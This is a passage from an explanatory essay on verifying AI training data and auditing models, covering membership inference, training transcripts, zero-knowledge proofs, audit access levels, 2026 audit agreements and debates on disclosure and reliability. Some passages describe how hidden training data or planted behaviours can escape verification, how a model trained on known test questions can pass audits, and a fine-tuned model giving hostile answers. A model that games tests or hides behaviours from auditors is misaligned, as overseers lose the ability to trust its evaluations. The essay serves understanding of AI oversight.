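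Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, on someone's data, argue that even a striking result against a commercial model would not be proof. To know how often the test makes false accusations, an investigator would have to train the same model without the text, which outsiders cannot do. They recommend planting evidence in advance. For example, a publisher could add a random nine-digit number to an article and later check how the model ranks that number among all the possible ones:

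chance of a false accusation ≤ accepted rank ÷ number of possibilities

If the publisher accepts any rank in the top 1,000 of the billion possible numbers as evidence of training, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. Watermarks in the text can serve the same purpose. For material that is already published, the best evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with *1984*. None of these methods can prove that a developer left a text out of the training data, because training on a text may leave no detectable trace.

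### Checking the training records

A developer that wants to prove what data it used can give a verifier much better evidence. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed handing over a training transcript, which contains the data in the order used, the code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier could repeat the whole run, but that would cost as much as the original training. They suggested cheaper checks:

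1. **Fix the starting point.** The developer calculates the random seed from the data itself. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing even one character of the data would change both. This makes it very hard to invent another dataset afterwards that leads to the same model.
2. **Look for recent memories.** A model does unusually well on data it has just trained on. If a checkpoint does no better on the preceding batch of data than on unseen text, the developer probably did not use that batch.
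3. **Repeat suspicious stretches.** If the weights jump unexpectedly between two checkpoints, the verifier repeats that part of the training and compares the results.

The new checks would add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training if the verifier sampled 1% of the data, and repeating parts of the run would add more. In experiments with small language models, the checks exposed transcripts that joined two different runs or listed data the developer had not used.

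Data that the developer used but left out of the transcript is harder to detect. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hide a modest amount of data in a few stretches of training, so their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted behaviours. This gap is serious because a small dataset can change a model a lot, as 6,000 examples of insecure code did to GPT-4o. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own training data as it trains.

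The verifier also has to see the data, the code and the weights, which most companies regard as trade secrets. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests running the checks on a group of computers that cannot communicate with the outside or store anything permanently. The verifier would receive only hashes, which are short codes calculated from the files. A hash reveals nothing useful about a file's contents but changes if anyone alters the file.

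### Proofs that keep the model secret

Cryptography offers another way to protect secrets. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers involved. The developer first publishes a short code that commits it to particular weights, then produces a proof that anyone can check within seconds.

Producing the proof is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a three-minute fine-tuning run would take about two days to prove. Proving that a reply came from the stated model may be becoming more practical, since one company reports a speed of 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights.

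Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, think that proving the full training of a large language model would take too much computation to be practical. Their method instead lets a developer prove how well the model scores on texts that an auditor chooses. The developer commits to a set of weights before the auditor chooses the texts, and so cannot adjust the model to suit them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and this time does not depend on how long the training lasted. The proof does not establish what data the model trained on.

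Secure hardware is a faster alternative. *Laminator* (2024) describes a system in which a protected part of a processor runs the training or testing and signs a statement of the result, so model cards and datasheets can include claims that outsiders can verify. Customers then have to trust the chip's maker as well as the signature.

### What auditors need to see

External auditors can combine these methods with their own tests, but what they can find depends on their access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels:

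| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to the auditor's own inputs | Tests and hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Attacks guided by that information |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to fine-tune | Stronger attacks, study of the model's internals, searches for hidden abilities |
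| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documents and the company's own test results | Better-chosen tests, and a way to trace problems to their source |

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that queries are not enough because an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. The auditor will probably miss a behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem. With white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, an auditor can search for inputs that make the model fail by using gradients, which measure how small changes to an input affect the output. This is much more efficient than guessing.

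Suppose a model might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model can collect answers that show no such bias, but the next answer might show it. An auditor who can also see the model's activations can check whether the model represents the user as liberal or conservative. If it doesn't, it cannot tailor its answers on that basis. Finding no such representation would be stronger evidence than a set of unbiased answers, provided that the auditor's tools are good enough to detect one if it is there.

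*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least query access. Query access gives direct evidence of how the system behaves, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that query access is not sufficient. An auditor who studied only the weights could miss a fault in the system prompt or the server software.

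Companies object to deeper access mainly because an auditor might leak the weights or trade secrets, which could help competitors or criminals. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work without taking anything away, either by running their analyses through an interface on the company's servers or by working in a secure room on its premises, as inspectors do at nuclear sites. Auditors could also be bound by confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors already are. Some risk would remain, because certain combinations of results could let someone reconstruct the weights, and no one has yet solved the problem of designing an interface that is both flexible and secure.

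### Audits in 2026

Audits in the United States still depend largely on companies' cooperation. On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that commits them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding and does not name the auditors or set detailed standards for what they must test.

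In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. This is close to what Casper and colleagues asked for. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that Choi and colleagues' method cannot verify.

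The auditors' independence is less secure. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that nobody had settled who should pay them or whom they should report to. It also reports that OpenAI had fired three employees. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, auditors depend on staff who feel free to talk to them.

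*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" and considers alternatives to having the audited company pay for the audit. A published level would help readers tell an audit based on a week of queries from one in which the auditors could see the training records.

### Accurate but uninformative

Verification can rule out some explanations for a model's behaviour. If a shop's chatbot starts promising refunds, a test may show that the provider has switched models, which would be a plausible cause. If the test finds no change, the shop can check its own prompt and policy pages first. Choi and colleagues expect verified training data to help auditors decide what to test.

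Confirming that a disclosure is true doesn't make it explain any more. An auditor could have verified that OpenAI rewarded a nerdy personality and still have had no reason to expect the model to mention goblins.

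## Is disclosure worth having if it does not explain behaviour?

Since even accurate documents may not explain a model's behaviour, critics argue that lawmakers and campaigners for transparency expect too much of disclosure. Defenders reply that disclosure has other uses, such as holding companies responsible for their choices. Some philosophers argue that people can reasonably trust a system that nobody understands, as long as it is reliable.

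### Seeing a system and understanding it

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) describes ten limits of transparency and questions the idea that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) summarises several of these limits, including two that apply strongly to neural networks. One is that seeing part of a system, such as a model's weights, is different from knowing how the system works. The other is that people who rely on transparency assume a system will stay the same while they examine it, although companies often update hosted models.

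Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, cites evidence that people who work with a machine-learning system do much worse just after such an update and recover only once they have learned when to rely on the new version.

These limits are a good reason not to replace testing with disclosure, but a weaker reason not to use disclosure to help with testing. OpenAI's staff could not read the goblin habit from the weights, but training records led them to the reward that caused it. A notice that a model changed on 3 May does not explain the change, but customers who read it know when to repeat their tests. Ananny and Crawford argue for forms of accountability that take the limits of transparency into account, not for secrecy.

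### What the data contains and why

Orr objects to training-data summaries even when they are accurate, because a description like "public web data" doesn't show how the pages were chosen. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run programs that collect web pages, but outsiders don't know how these programs find pages or which they collect first. These choices can favour older, well-linked English-language pages from institutions.

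Orr thinks more detail might not help, because developers write documentation afterwards and turn a series of improvised decisions into a tidy story. In *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford interviewed dataset creators and found that they relied on shortcuts to compile the data and to judge its quality. Suppose a developer drops a million forum posts because nobody has time to check them, then writes in the documentation that it "filtered the data for quality". Readers would not realise that the developer had made a choice they could object to. Orr therefore wants developers to disclose how they work and why they make their choices.

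Some questionnaires already ask for reasons. According to Wan and colleagues, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has 12 indicators on how and why companies acquired their data, including the instructions they gave to data workers, and others on why they processed it. But companies can tidy up their reasons as easily as their methods. The forms also may not suit everyone who has to fill them in. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026), a review of 59 papers on tools for documenting datasets, found that the tools tend to be too general and to reflect their creators' needs.

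A developer's reasons also do little to explain a model's behaviour, as the case of OpenAI's nerdy personality shows. Orr's proposal is more useful for accountability. If a developer left out a dialect to save money, its speakers can object to that decision without knowing how the model processes their words.

### Judging a system by its purpose and results

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, objects to calling any system wholly inscrutable. That claim only excuses the people who chose to use the system. They decided that it was fit for some purpose, and outsiders can ask what that decision was based on. Outsiders can also examine the system's design and goals, and compare its inputs with its outputs. Kroll calls it malpractice for a company to have no good grounds for thinking its system is suitable.

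Kroll gives the example of a lender whose model learns that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes. Good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, so a reviewer should reject the model however strong the correlation is. Kroll therefore wants policy to require companies to state their assumptions, their choices and their grounds for thinking a system adequate, instead of explaining each thing the system does. Under such a policy, a shop would have to say what its chatbot is for, how often it misstated the refund policy in tests and what error rate the shop considered acceptable. If the chatbot made a customer a false promise, the customer could use that information even if nobody could explain why the chatbot made the promise.

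The argument works less well for general-purpose models. The reviewer can reject the lender's model only after finding out that it uses clothing. That is easy if clothing is on a list of inputs, but hard if a network is judging video interviews. A language model also has no single purpose to judge it against. Knowing the design and goals may not be enough either. Betley and colleagues knew what they were training GPT-4o to do when they fine-tuned it on insecure code, but its hostile answers still surprised them.

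Kroll accepts that understanding a system may take careful experiments, and could say that surprises like this are a reason to test more or delay release. He would be right about responsibility, since a company that cannot predict what its model will do still chooses whether to sell it. But this means that someone can "understand" a system, in Kroll's sense, and have no idea why it gave a particular answer.

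### Uses that do not depend on explanation

Wan and colleagues argue that transparency about AI companies is necessary for corporate governance, for reducing harm to society and for competition. For example, a business can compare two companies' rules on keeping customer data without knowing how either model works. The 2023 edition of the Index, from Stanford CRFM, adds that researchers who don't know what the industry does cannot describe its effects on society or propose improvements. It also concedes that transparency alone does not make companies responsible, that companies can game it, and that it can create an illusion of progress.

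Public pressure can at least produce more disclosure. When companies were asked to write their own reports for the Index in 2024, they revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But scores fell the following year, and a company that publishes more does not necessarily behave better.

Two of the Index's researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on a more critical study. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue that disclosure laws often ask for the wrong information for their stated aims:

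| What someone wants to know | The least that would answer the question |
|---|---|
| Does the training data include personal information? | A general description of the data |
| Does it include my name or my book? | A way to search the data for a particular item |
| Does it represent people like me? | A large random sample, or all the data |

Some laws, including California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act, require only general descriptions of training data. A representative dataset does not guarantee an unbiased model, and a developer can sometimes correct for an unrepresentative dataset. For example, if a dialect makes up a tenth of the examples, the developer can count each of them nine times to give the dialect as much weight as all the other examples combined.

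Enforcement is another weakness. Shen and colleagues point out that nutrition labels, to which advocates often compare AI disclosure, have a poor record. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agencies responsible for food labels nevertheless abandoned random sampling as a way to check them. In California, disclosing too little may be cheaper for a developer than complying with AB 2013, because the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, while full disclosure could help copyright holders sue for far more.

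Companies can also obey a disclosure law in ways that defeat its purpose. After US law required companies to declare sesame on labels, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to face a penalty for declaring too much than too little. A developer can similarly state that its data "may" include personal information. That statement is safe for the company whatever the data contains, so readers learn very little from it.

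### Trusting a reliable system

A person doesn't need to understand a thermometer to trust its readings. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, defend a similar view of computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. According to their theory, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, one that gives true results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for reliability:

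- **Verification and validation:** checks that the program calculates correctly and that its results match the world.
- **Robustness analysis:** checks on whether the results survive changes in the assumptions.
- **A history of success and failure:** how well the same methods have worked before.
- **Expert knowledge:** the skill of the people who build and use the simulation.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 ID photographs to tell criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a program separates two groups, where guessing scores 0.5. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, so the original result was not simply due to memorising photographs. Durán still considers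 the network unreliable, because crime is a social and legal category and no accepted body of knowledge supports inferring criminality from a face.

Reliabilism therefore reduces the need to explain a system, but outsiders still need disclosure to judge whether the system is reliable. They need its test results, a record of its past failures and some account of what it measures.

Language models are a difficult case because people use them for so many things. Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that models that are highly accurate under training conditions can fail unexpectedly in real use. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), errors often come from prompts that differ substantially from the training data. For example, the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be rare in the training data and may lead certain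 models to answer wrongly.

A model can also become less reliable without changing. Suppose a shop's chatbot answers 99% of delivery questions correctly but only 70% of refund questions. If nine questions in ten are about delivery, it is right 96% of the time. After Christmas, when half the questions are about refunds, its accuracy falls to 84.5%. Hatherley makes a similar point about medicine. A diagnostic system might do better than doctors across a whole population but worse for patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison to the other.

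Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only in some places. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' judgement. A defender of reliabilism could likewise trust the shop's chatbot on deliveries but not on refunds. This is reasonable if the shop keeps separate records for each kind of question, but it doesn't help with kinds of questions nobody has tested.

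In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that even a high success rate does not justify trust. A parachute that opens 99% of the time is statistically reliable, but nobody should trust it if it nearly fails on every jump. Pritchard thinks that generative AI is a similarly fragile source of information. A chatbot that gave a customer the right refund policy might have given the wrong one if the customer had worded the question slightly differently.

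Testers can look for this kind of fragility by rewording questions, and Durán's idea of reliability already covers how a system tends to behave across a range of cases, as well as its past record. But testers can try only a few of the possible wordings, and philosophers still disagree about how much this matters. Baron holds that sound evidence from experience can justify trust in AI that nobody can explain. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, finds this view stronger than one critic, Fan, allows.

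How reliable a system needs to be also depends on what people do with it. An error rate of 2% might be acceptable for film recommendations but not for drug doses. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that any assessment of reliability must consider the system's users and the ethical stakes. They add that users need access to a justification, which usually requires institutions to divide the work of checking. A medical regulator, for example, can review model test records that a patient cannot.

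### Choosing a model that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) rejects the assumption that important decisions require a black box. COMPAS, the proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. A model with three short rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. It is also less prone to typing errors because it needs fewer entries. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, about 73% of forms will have at least one.

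Rudin is equally critical of keeping the black box and explaining it with a second, simpler model. Nobody would need the original if the simple model agreed with it in every case, and a simple model that agrees 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten. The simple model can also be misleading when the two agree. The news organisation ProPublica built a model that approximated COMPAS using race, among other things, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history, so ProPublica's model did not reveal how COMPAS worked.

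Most of Rudin's evidence comes from structured data, such as a table with columns for age and past convictions. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. But nobody has found a short list of rules that can translate a letter, write a program and answer a customer. Rudin's argument therefore does not show that a general-purpose model could be both readable and as capable as today's language models.

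Rudin's argument does apply to the decision to use a black-box model for a particular task. A bank could let a chatbot help people fill in a loan application but use a short, published scoring rule to decide who gets the loan. A shop could do the same with refunds. The chatbot might still misreport a decision, but staff could check what it said against the rule. Rudin sees the main obstacle as commercial, because companies can charge for predictions from a secret model but would struggle to charge for a few rules that anyone can copy.

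### Different readers need different information

No single document suits everyone who wants to know about a model. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) points out that investors want to know about financial risks, governments about effects on society and the economy, and campaigners about effects on people's rights. A test score that is useful to an AI researcher may be no use to an investor.

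*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 people who work on AI policy.

| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of system cards or have used them | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Know of model cards or have used them | 32% | 76% | 70% |

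The groups wanted similar things, above all accurate answers and protection of their privacy. They differed much more in whether they thought the relevant information was available. Users especially missed being told how confident a system is in its answer. This would help them judge a particular reply, which a summary of the training data hardly does.

The information people wanted also depended on what they were doing. Smith and colleagues asked them to choose the three most useful kinds of information in different situations. The share of users who chose a statement of what the system should not be used for rose from 12% for unimportant questions to 44% for health questions. Builders became more interested in information such as audits and training data when they had to choose between models.

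The percentages may not hold for the wider public, because Smith and colleagues found participants through an online research platform and their own contacts. The survey also measured what people said they wanted, not whether the information improved their decisions.

Murray-Rust and colleagues use an older distinction between nominal and effective transparency. Transparency is only nominal if the intended readers cannot understand the information or do anything with it. A 300-page system card may be effective for a safety researcher and nominal for nearly everyone else. Shen and colleagues suggest writing disclosure rules with intermediaries in mind, such as journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can turn technical documents into advice. A consumer group could use the card to tell shops which models handle refund questions badly, if the card contains that information.

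### Can disclosure mislead people?

Too much information can leave people no better protected. US home buyers may face 50 different disclosure forms for a federal home loan, and Shen and colleagues report that the forms overwhelm borrowers and do not curb predatory lending. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) warns that disclosure can also shift responsibility from the company to the customer. If a shop mentions on page 40 of a document that its chatbot sometimes invents refunds, it may feel entitled to blame customers who believed the chatbot.

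Some explanations give people unwarranted confidence. One popular tool highlights the parts of a picture that influenced a network's decision. Rudin shows a picture of a dog in which the tool highlights essentially the same areas for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the explanation for "husky" might think that the network had recognised the dog for good reasons.

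Experts can make this mistake too. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists trusted popular explanation tools too much and misused them because the charts gave them a false sense of security. Even accurate information may not help. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people who could see how a simple model worked did not make better decisions with it.

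This evidence concerns explanation tools and models built for one task, and none of the studies tested whether reading a system card makes people trust a chatbot too much. In Smith and colleagues' survey, 71% of users had never heard of system cards, so a more common problem is probably that the people who rely on chatbots never see the warnings.
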